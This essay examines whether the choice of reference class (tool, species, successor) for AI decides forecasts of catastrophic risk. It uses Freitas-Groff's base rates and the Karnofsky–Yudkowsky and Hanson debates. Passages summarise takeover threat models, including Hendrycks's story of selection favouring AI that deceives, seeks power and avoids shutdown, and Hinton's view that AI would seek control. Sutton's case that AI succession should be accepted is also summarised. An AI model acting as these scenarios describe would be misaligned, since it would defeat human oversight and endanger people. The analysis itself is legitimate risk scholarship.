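# Tool, Species or Successor: Whether the Choice of Reference Class for AI Presupposes the Answer

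## Reference classes, base rates and the argument in outline

Reference class forecasting estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events happened before. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy using the crash rate of drivers the same age. The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the base rate. Psychologists recommend the method because people who reason only from the details of the case at hand tend to be too optimistic. Writers on artificial intelligence have tried to apply it to the much harder question of whether AI more capable than humans would do humanity catastrophic harm. No such system has a track record, so they look for similar events in history, but they disagree about which events are similar. Critics of the method argue that this is really a disagreement about AI, and that choosing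 a reference class already determines most of the answer.

Suppose two people want to estimate how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that outperforms people across the whole range of intellectual work) is to drive humanity extinct. One treats it as an invention and looks at earlier inventions that seemed threatening in their day. The other treats it as a new species and looks at what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species, usually humans, arrived. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) calculates both figures. It gives a weighted average of 3.94% for inventions, and estimates that 6.69% of species die out within fifty years because of the newcomer. For known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, it gives about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the figure for species. The essay *Red Teaming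 Existential Risk from AI* argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct.

Freitas-Groff calls his exercise rough, and the figure for inventions depends heavily on a starting assumption, since no invention has yet wiped out humanity. But better data would not remove the gap between these forecasters, because they disagree about what sort of thing AI is.

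### Where the outside view works

The standard example of the method comes from a textbook project. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education of the need for a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making, and assembled a team to write it. After about a year of Friday meetings, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, and all fell between eighteen and thirty months.

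He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other groups that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from this stage on. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished. Of the rest, he could not think of one that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When asked to compare the present team with them, he ranked it slightly below average. Fox had made his earlier guess along with everyone else, without using what he already knew about the other teams. The team carried on regardless. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

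Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. On the inside view, the forecaster reasons from the workings and details of the case, such as the chapters planned, the time the first two took and the mood of the team. On the outside view, they set those details aside and start from the base rate of a reference class. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son plays centre for his high-school basketball team, you raise your guess.

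He also says that the match between Fox's range and the eight years was "surely a fluke" and is no evidence for the method. His argument is more general: an outside view will put the forecaster in the right region if the reference class is properly chosen. Nearly everything in the dispute about AI depends on that condition.

Experiments give firmer support than the anecdote. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

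In a later study in the same paper, 123 students received a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. A control group predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Another group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. This hardly helped, as they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The remaining students recalled their usual habits, worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

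The average optimism vanished in the last group, but the errors did not shrink. Students missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 in the control group, though their errors now went in both directions. The past cases therefore corrected a bias without making the forecasts more accurate. Remembering those cases also did almost nothing until the students were made to connect them with the task at hand, which suggests that even with one's own homework, somebody has to judge whether the old cases are relevant to the new one.

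That judgement was easy here. The students had done plenty of earlier assignments, and Fox knew quite a few earlier teams. The old cases resembled one another, and the new case resembled them about as closely. The kinds of problems that had slowed the earlier teams (Kahneman mentions divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies) were likely to slow this one too, even if nobody could say which would come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compares such a forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. The earlier draws are informative because they came from the same barrel. Nobody in Kahneman's meeting disputed that Fox's teams were relevant, even though the implication was painful.

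### One case, many classes

That kind of agreement is not always possible. An insurer might need to estimate how likely a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. Fifty-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. He belongs to all of these classes and countless others, and probability theory does not determine which one the insurer should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice is sensible for the insurer but of little use for superhuman AI, because the narrowest class that contains it has no past members.

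The problem looks worst for frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency within a class. On their account, changing the class changes the probability, and a single event has no probability of its own. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the rival accounts have the same problem in other forms, though many philosophers have thought it fatal only to frequentism. These rivals are the classical account (count the equally possible cases), the logical account (measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim), the propensity account (a probability is a physical tendency) and the subjectivist account (a probability is a person's degree of belief). If he is right, a forecaster who says her 5% is only a degree of belief still has to explain which facts about the case it rests on, and why she chose those facts.

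*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) shows that someone who must assign many individual probabilities at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, but not to solve it for any single case. An insurer, for example, can check its classes against what happens to thousands of customers. On most accounts, superhuman AI will arrive only once, so people forecasting its arrival have no comparable set of outcomes to check against.

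### How "reference class tennis" got its name

Writers on AI met the problem in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the thread. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quoted a review of Kahneman and Tversky's work and suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation, when they should look at how long similar innovations took.

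Yudkowsky (2005), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. The method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like draws from the same barrel. He distinguished this from drawing an analogy with a past event, and wrote that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. He thought Kahneman's curriculum was different because its reference class was obvious. He reserved the term "outside view" for cases where you can open a statistical paper or ask an expert and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. He declined to say what makes a class obvious, because he thought any list of criteria would only help people rationalise the class they already liked.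 That worry is fair, but it left his opponents with no test they could apply.

To Hanson, Yudkowsky's standard looked like an example of what Kahneman and Dan Lovallo warn about in the paper that had set off the discussion, where people treat important problems as unique even when useful statistics on similar cases exist. Hanson argued that one can run a statistical analysis on any set of cases, including the set of past predictions he had proposed, and that some analyses will work better than others. He thought the inside view is so often bad that a crude outside view is typically a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat the intuition of people who know the case well. The evidence for that claim comes from forecasts that people make repeatedly and can score afterwards, so it supports Hanson only if AI is enough like those cases. Yudkowsky offered no data on how people choose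 their analogies.

Hanson later built his own outside view from the times when growth had suddenly sped up. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every fifteen. Extrapolating from these jumps, he got a next mode of growth with a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which Plato argues that the soul survives death because death resembles sleep. In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson protested that he had never presented his outside view as the only one or the best. Critics of reference classes also have to answer his point that when a subject is very uncertain, it is harder to agree on a class but also harder to trust an inside analysis, because the analyst must pick a few factors out of many and guess at the rest.

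The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from Yudkowsky's 2010 post on the forum Less Wrong, which compares three forecasts. A commenter called taw had classed belief in a "Singularity", the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world, with other beliefs that a new world is coming. By taw's count such beliefs have never come true, so taw forecast that nothing would happen. Hanson used the class of sudden changes in growth and forecast a rapid acceleration of the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself far ahead of everyone else. If he had to choose a reference class, he wrote, he would group that event with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

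He did not offer this as a serious rival. He pointed out that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that the event had been like the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or the prophecies of Daniel, but the comparison would not have helped anyone predict it. He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

Yudkowsky also complained that taw, and Hanson in one post, had used the outside view to declare further argument suspect. Hanson objected in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He also thought the contrast between inside and outside views was overdrawn, since they lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded one's abstractions are. Yudkowsky's answer was to drop the labels, list the underlying events as bare facts, and see how much they still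 suggest about AI. He thought agriculture, treated this way, suggests rather little. Another commenter went further, arguing that in cases like these people search selectively for a reference class that supports a conclusion they already hold, and that at best this conclusion comes from an inside view. If so, the forecast rests on the inside view, and the base rate adds no independent support.

In 2012, in an argument over whether advanced AI would resemble software such as Google Maps, which gives advice and leaves the driving to the user, Yudkowsky listed three marks of reference class tennis. There are many possible classes, and each player has a different favourite. The new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another. And the player cites the class to shut down counterargument, on the ground that things always happen that way. The marks are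 useful, but because of the second, accusing someone of reference class tennis means asserting that AI is unlike the cases they cite, which they will probably deny. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes a milder version of the complaint, in which Yudkowsky observes only that everyone who uses the outside view seems to arrive at a different class and a different answer.

Freitas-Groff finds the objection "informative but not all that damning". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their base rates may still mark out a reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. His example is that the more we anchor on what humans did to other animals, the more we should worry about AI. This is a sensible defence of making the list, but it leaves open how much anyone should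 anchor on that case, which is a large concession to the critic. It is hard to see how to decide that without a view about how closely AI will resemble an incoming species.

### The argument in six steps

The exchanges from 2005 to 2012 contain the parts of a single argument, mixed with a quarrel about who was cutting off whom. The argument, in order and without the quarrel, is as follows.

1. The base rate depends on the reference class. A forecaster who moves AI from one class to another gets a new number without having learned anything new about AI.

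2. The reference class depends on what the forecaster takes AI to be. People who think of it as a tool look up inventions, and people who think of it as a species or as humanity's successor look up extinctions and displacements. A rule that picked the class without any such opinion would break the argument at this point.

3. What the forecaster takes AI to be includes a view of its goals and its capabilities. A tool has no goals of its own, that is, no aims that it pursues across situations and that its developers and users did not intend. An invading species has aims that owe nothing to the residents, and enough ability to act on them.

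4. Those goals and capabilities are what the parties disagree about. What AI will want and what it will be able to do are object-level questions, meaning questions about AI itself, as opposed to questions about how to reason.

5. So base rates cannot settle the disagreement. Each side's number already depends on its answer to the question that the number was meant to help with.

6. So evidence about AI itself must settle it, if anything can. This step needs a further assumption, that people can read such evidence without first choosing what to compare AI with, and Hanson's remark about uncertainty and inside views is a reason to doubt it.

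## What "tool", "species" and "successor" each assume

The third step of the argument is that anyone who calls AI a tool, a species or a successor has already taken a view of its goals and capabilities. We can check this by looking at what people who use these words believe about the four questions that matter most for forecasting danger: whether AI will have goals of its own, how capable it will be compared with humans, whether humans will keep control of it, and whether it reproduces or undergoes something like natural selection.

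*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, a demon and the new electricity. It groups "tool", "mind children" and "successor" with "animal" and "slave", as descriptions of how people relate to AI. The tool analogy leads policymakers to ask about reliability and engineering, since nobody has a special relationship with an object. The successor analogy raises questions about the long-term course of history and what humans would owe to posthumans. "Species" has no entry of its own. The nearest entries are organisms, animals, aliens and evolutionary processes, which suggests that people mean several things by the word.

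Sometimes the choice of analogy decides the answer. Maas notes that international lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, with very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. He thinks an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is a reasonable view for a lawyer deciding which existing rules to extend to a new machine. It is less useful to a forecaster, because a forecast can be wrong, and its accuracy depends on which features AI shares with the past cases.

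### Tool

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the clearest account of AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why he would not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, to donors. One of his objections was that its staff assumed any AGI would act on the world in pursuit of a goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in this process would lead the program to trick anyone.

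Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and which other actions scored well. In most modern software the programmer can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought the same would probably hold for AGI. He called it "a category error" to say that such a program wants something. His reference class was all the software written so far, and since practically all of it can run as a tool, he thought this should be the default picture of AGI.

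Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI could be vastly more intelligent than any human, and useful enough to help work out how to make agents safe. But he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute built and switched on the friendliest agent it could, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He judged the two differently because a tool only displays its plans, while an agent carries them out.

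Karnofsky also noticed that his opponents' conclusions depended on their definitions. People often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro as an argument that AGI would have certain goals. Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish its goals by acting in the world, so his definition already included the premise Karnofsky disputed. Much the same is arguably true of Karnofsky's own term, since he defined a tool as something without motivations.

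Yudkowsky replied within a few months. He argued that "tool" makes a hard engineering problem sound like a matter of leaving something out. A superhuman planner would have to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for good plans without trying them all, and explain the result, and nobody knew how to build any of those parts. He expected the insides of such a tool to look much like the insides of an agent. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to approve the plan on trust. Scoring the system on how happy the user ends up would not help, because the best-scoring plan might be to persuade the user to take drugs.

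Yudkowsky also disputed the reference class, arguing that most software does not make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the software they deal with directly. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's default, but it proves less than Yudkowsky needed. A car's fuel controller acts without permission, and nobody worries that it has goals of its own. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents conflates acting with having goals.

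Karnofsky later gave up much of his position. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first, and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. He had not seen any AI researcher use an argument like his, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered much. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding good results, and it seemed to him that this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had counted on people being able to see how a system reached its conclusions, but modern methods made that extremely hard. He still saw some potential in the tool approach.

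In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will push people towards agents. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast, so firms have a reason to remove the overseer. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting, and that a system that chooses its own data and experiments will learn faster. One can reply that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to predict fixed data, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture.

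Gwern has turned out to be right on the commercial question. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to outrun their rivals, and attributed this to "shortsighted greed" in a programmer who ignored conventional wisdom about safety. Companies now build agents openly and advertise them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google presented agents at their developer conferences a few months later. So the prediction that AGI would stay in tool mode by default looks wrong, at least for the products that companies now sell. The agents' popularity with customers does not show whether they have goals that nobody intended.

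Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a different reason for thinking that AI will serve people. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate others is a product of evolution, and that AI never had to evolve. LeCun wants machines that plan and act, and he expects them to exceed human intelligence eventually. He wants engineers to give them objectives and build in guardrails. Unlike Karnofsky, who thought a tool would be safe because it had no goals, LeCun thinks a machine with goals can be safe if people choose them.

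The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and use the species label to describe a view they reject. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that both utopians and doomsayers tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

### Species

The best-known comparison between species is about capability and control, and comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he points out that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and that gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Few people bear gorillas ill will, but humans are more intelligent and want the land for other things.

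Russell's account of where an AI's goals come from is quite different, and closer to that of a badly designed tool. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and the people he loved turned to gold too. Russell worries that engineers will likewise give a powerful machine an objective that leaves out most of what they care about. By carrying out its instructions too well, such a machine could drive people out as thoroughly as humans drove out gorillas, even if it had no will to live and no hostility to humans.

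Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He says he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, usually citing a baby's control over its mother. He thinks a system that can set its own sub-goals will learn that more control helps with almost any goal. He also stresses that, unlike members of a biological species, identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then pool what they learned. In his view, the dangerous goals come from planning, so they would appear even without anything like evolution.

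Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, used the same word in a much friendlier way. In a 2024 TED talk, he suggested thinking of AI as something like a new "digital species" and predicted that people would come to see these systems as companions. He also wants developers to prevent AI from setting its own goals or improving itself without oversight. In his account, the species remains under human control because people decide which abilities it gets. Someone who took the label literally and based a forecast on what happened to other animals when humans arrived would reach a conclusion that Suleyman does not share.

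Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, bases his version of the argument on natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members vary, keep their traits from one generation to the next, and differ in how well they spread. He thinks AI development fits this description because many developers make many kinds of system and companies copy those that do well.

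Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story. Companies use AI to write emails, then to run advertising, and after months without a mistake they stop checking its work. They give it open-ended instructions and access to a bank account. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it does better, and rivals adopt systems like it. After many rounds of copying, the most common systems are ones that deceive people, seek power and avoid shutdown, though no company wanted this. Animals need many generations to change noticeably, but AI could go through a generation in minutes. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and "far from certain", and suggests ways to resist the process, including constraints on what AI may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

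The gorilla comparison and the selection argument therefore call for different remedies. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what humans want and so defer to them. If he is right about the cause of the danger, a good enough design could remove it. If Hendrycks is right, one company's careful design achieves little, because AI from less careful companies will outcompete it.

However, selection alone does not make something a species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the same conditions to various technologies. Phones vary, and manufacturers copy the ones that sell, but phones have not become selfish. Hendrycks's argument that selection makes AI dangerous also depends on AI being able to plan and act on its own behalf, which people who call AI a tool dispute.

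Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, also starts from evolution but concludes that AI has no goals of its own. Living things have goals, he argues, because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Selection has given them preferences that help them avoid harm, which is why an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so he sees no source for a drive to survive, compete or dominate.

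Heylighen and Hendrycks agree that natural selection gave animals selfish goals, but they disagree about whether competition between companies could give AI selfish goals too. Heylighen's account fits a chatbot that answers a question and stops. It is a worse fit for the AI in Hendrycks's story, which works for months on a vague instruction and has money to spend, because staying in operation would help it do almost anything its owner asked. But that AI also spreads by serving its owner, so Hendrycks still has to explain how a system that companies copy for its usefulness would end up working against humans in general. No animal species spread by selling its services to another, so we would have to study AI systems to find out whether this would happen.

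Academic writers sometimes build the species picture into their definitions, as Omohundro did with goals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many describe AI as a competitor that humans are racing against, and a considerable proportion connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or some other state of mind. One paper defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. Another predicts that AI will develop motivations when it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers openly criticize this literature, and they did not sample blogs, books or commentaries, which they say dominate the debate. Their findings have little bearing on Russell's or Hinton's arguments, which do not need AI to be conscious.

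### Successor

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Bareis and colleagues quote its warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other writers have welcomed much the same prospect.

The roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's successors in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to match human intelligence within decades and then surpass it by designing their own improvements. He regarded them as humanity's offspring because they would inherit human culture, though not human genes, and he thought humans would eventually step aside for them as parents do.

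Robin Hanson argues against the fear of AI by treating AI systems as descendants, because people make them and they inherit much of human culture. Each generation already loses control of the world to the next, whose values it often dislikes. In his view, anyone alarmed by the values of future AI should also be alarmed by the values of distant human descendants, which would drift a long way too.

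Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover to AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview he said he thinks succession is inevitable because no single authority governs the world, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the most resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to regard such beings as their offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified.

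Sutton's remark shows how the label "successor" changes what is in dispute. Its past cases are generations, and older generations are always replaced, so a forecaster who uses it gets a base rate of 100% for replacement. People who fear AI and people who welcome it may both expect it to replace humans, but they disagree about whether that would be a loss.

The word "replacement" also covers very different events. A farmer's children replace her if they take over the farm when she dies at ninety, and also if they drive her off the land at fifty, but most people would call only the second case wrong. Generations have mostly replaced each other peacefully, as the old died of natural causes. Grouping AI with them assumes that it would also wait for humans to die naturally rather than force them out.

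Descent from humans is not enough to make a successor a good one. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is told to maximise human happiness, measures it by counting smiling faces, and fills the universe with microscopic ones. Humans would have made this AI, like the machines Moravec hoped for, but hardly anyone would want it as an heir. Heylighen also argues that feeling requires a body that can come to harm, which language models lack. If he is right and the same holds for later systems, both of which are open to dispute, succession would end feeling, and Hanson's comparison with human descendants would fail on the point many people care about most.

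Evidence about AI could in principle settle whether a successor would be violent or have feelings, but not whether the succession would be good. Suppose two people agree that AI will take over gradually, that it will be conscious and that no one alive will suffer for it. One welcomes the change because they care that knowledge and intelligence continue in some form, while the other is appalled because they care that human beings continue to exist. They disagree about value. Neither a base rate, which records only how often replacement has happened, nor any discovery about how AI works would show who is right. The sixth step of the argument, which leaves the dispute to evidence about AI itself, does not cover this part of it.

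### Where the labels overlap

The table sets out what these writers believe on the four matters.

| Label and writer | Goals of its own | Capability compared with humans | Human control | Reproduction or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: Karnofsky in 2012 | None | Could be far greater | People keep it by deciding which plans to carry out | No part in the argument |
| Tool: LeCun | None; engineers set the objectives | Eventually greater | People keep it through built-in guardrails | AI did not evolve, so it has no urge to dominate |
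| Species: Russell | Not needed; a badly stated objective is enough | Greater | People lose it unless designers change their methods | No part in the argument |
| Species: Hinton | Likely, because control helps with most tasks | Greater | Doubtful | Copies pool what they learn |
| Species: Suleyman | Developers should prevent them | Growing fast | People must keep it | Developers should prevent unsupervised self-improvement |
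| Species: Hendrycks | Likely, because competition favours selfish systems | Greater in all domains | People give it up bit by bit | Central to the argument |
| Successor: Moravec | Yes | Far greater | People hand it over in the end | Machines design their own improvements |
| Successor: Hanson | Yes, with much inherited from human culture | Greater | Each generation loses it to the next | Descent from humans |
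| Successor: Sutton | Yes | Greater | People lose it and should not cling to it | The most intelligent gain resources and power |

Nearly everyone in the table expects AI to become more capable than humans, so the labels do little to distinguish their views on capability. The labels match views on goals and control more closely, but imperfectly. On control, Suleyman is closer to LeCun than to Hendrycks. Russell and Hinton give similar warnings but differ on where AI's goals come from.

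This weakens the third step of the argument as stated, because we can't infer what a person thinks AI will want from the word "species" alone. But it also makes the word less useful for choosing a reference class. A forecaster still has to ask which features of a species the speaker has in mind, and by then they are discussing AI's goals and abilities directly.

Comparisons with the same animals can support different conclusions. In his 2012 post, Karnofsky compared humans with mosquitoes to question whether even a very powerful hostile AI would choose to attack. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, do not care about their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. He could imagine people preferring honest trade with mosquitoes if that were possible.

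One system can also fit two labels. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, writes in a 2025 post reproduced on the blog New Savanna that "Agents can still be tools". Krier once had more sympathy for the idea of AI as a different species with its own goals. He still thinks this is possible but far from self-evident, and he expects many models from different companies and governments, each with its own incentives. An agent that books flights for a company acts in the world, unlike Karnofsky's tool, but it still serves the company's purposes, and the company can stop using it afterwards. The label that fits a system may also change over time. In Hendrycks's story, the systems start out as office assistants, and people have good reason to call them tools until selection changes them.

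Calling AI a tool also doesn't mean that it is safe. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on Less Wrong, distinguishes between something that decides to kill you and something that kills you by accident or misuse. Only the first requires a machine with aims. Gwern points out that people can misuse even a tool that works exactly as its makers intended, and that they check its answers less as they come to trust it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about 440 million dollars in under an hour when faulty software, which had no goals of its own, placed a flood of unwanted orders. On a smaller scale, drivers who each follow Google Maps' best route can clog the roads and slow everyone down, a complaint that Gwern reports from Los Angeles in particular.

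Karnofsky called tools dangerous, though much safer than agents. A nuclear warhead has no aims, and people fear it because of what other people might do with it. Someone certain that AI will only ever be a tool can therefore still expect a catastrophe, caused by the people who use it.

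## How the choice of class fixes the probability

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to derive a probability from it. Freitas-Groff's 2023 collection of base rates shows how much the probability depends on the class, and he publishes his working, so readers can trace each figure. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AGI. He made many judgement calls and asks readers not to treat the result as the final word.

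He groups past cases under several headings and estimates how likely the bad outcome is within fifty years. Three of these headings bear most directly on whether AI is more like a tool or a species.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted mean over fifty years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | Share of existing species that die out because of it | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |
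| Threatening inventions | Estimated chance that one causes human extinction, given that none has so far | 3.94% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Modelled chance that the threat ends humanity | 0.00539% | 0 to 0.056% |

The percentages measure different quantities. The species figure is a proportion of other species. The invention figure is the estimated chance of something that has never happened. The figure for known threats comes mostly from models. For asteroids, it uses the chance that one more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth. For biological weapons, it assumes that death tolls follow a power law, in which enormous events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve, and extends that pattern to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these are not standard frequencies.

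Anyone who uses the species figure as a forecast for humanity must assume that humanity is a typical resident species. When humans arrived, some resident species, such as mammoths, died out, while others, such as rats, did well. Someone who thinks people would adapt as well as rats has reason to choose a probability below 6.69%, and someone who thinks people would be in the way, like a large animal that needs a lot of land, has reason to choose a higher one.

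The probability also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. Raising the threshold to 10% lowers the rate to 0.2%. Freitas-Groff's averages are roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction, depending on the method, but 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI might come to control. Two people can consult the same history and reach very different levels of worry if one asks about extinction and the other about loss of control.

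### One class, many numbers

Choosing "species" as the class does not settle the number either, as the range from 0 to 67% suggests. The 67% is the share of genera (groups of closely related species) of very large animals, or megafauna, that disappeared soon after humans reached them. The zero comes from studies of island birds, whose risk of extinction did not rise when a plant-eating mammal was introduced. Introducing a predatory mammal raised it by about 0.6 percentage points.

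Many of the figures in between come from averaging the human record of extinctions over a class that includes other clever animals. About half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. There are eight species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the others have never wiped anything out, so the average great ape species is responsible for the loss of 6.25% of megafauna species. Averaged over all 450 or so primate species, the figure drops to 0.11%. All three calculations use the same extinctions and differ only in whether the class is humans, great apes or primates.

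Which of these classes to use depends on what advantage one expects AI to have over people. If it resembles the advantage of humans over other animals, the class should contain only humans. If it is more like a chimpanzee's advantage over a monkey, the larger classes are better. Freitas-Groff suggests that the human record may be a special case, but that it may also be the most informative one for superhuman AGI, because humans are the most intelligent species.

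The speed of arrival makes a similar difference. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this with the worry that AI might become powerful very quickly. A forecaster who expects that should use the American and Australian figures, and one who expects decades of gradual improvement should use the African and Eurasian ones.

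When Freitas-Groff posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter proposed a narrower class. The commenter suggested that people facing AI may be less like mammoths than like Neanderthals and other early humans when *Homo sapiens* arrived, because AI is likely to compete with people for the same things. Freitas-Groff had already considered this class and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of about one in eighteen species of the genus *Homo*, or roughly 6%. He left the figure out and gave the general species class more weight because the record was so unclear. Climate change may have killed off most of the other species, and some disappeared largely by interbreeding with the newcomers, which he did not count as extinction.

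*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that choosing how to describe a case does not fix the prediction, since insurers can have different mortality tables that give different ratios. It concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem. But for people who disagree about AI, its first point seems to add to the trouble, because they could all agree to call AI a species and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds. Even the average for the species class depends on how it is calculated. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% in Freitas-Groff's summary and 8.24% in the body of his paper, while the geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very high values, is 0.524%.

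### Counting is also classing

The invention figure looks more objective because it seems to require only a count. No threatening invention has wiped out humanity, so the figure is zero however many inventions are counted.

But a clean record does not prove that the risk is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistics paper on estimating rare events, considers an event with a 0.5% chance of happening on each trial. In a thousand trials, there is about a 0.67% chance that it never happens. In 81 trials, that chance is about two-thirds. If every dangerous invention so far had carried a one-in-200 risk, we would probably still have survived them all.

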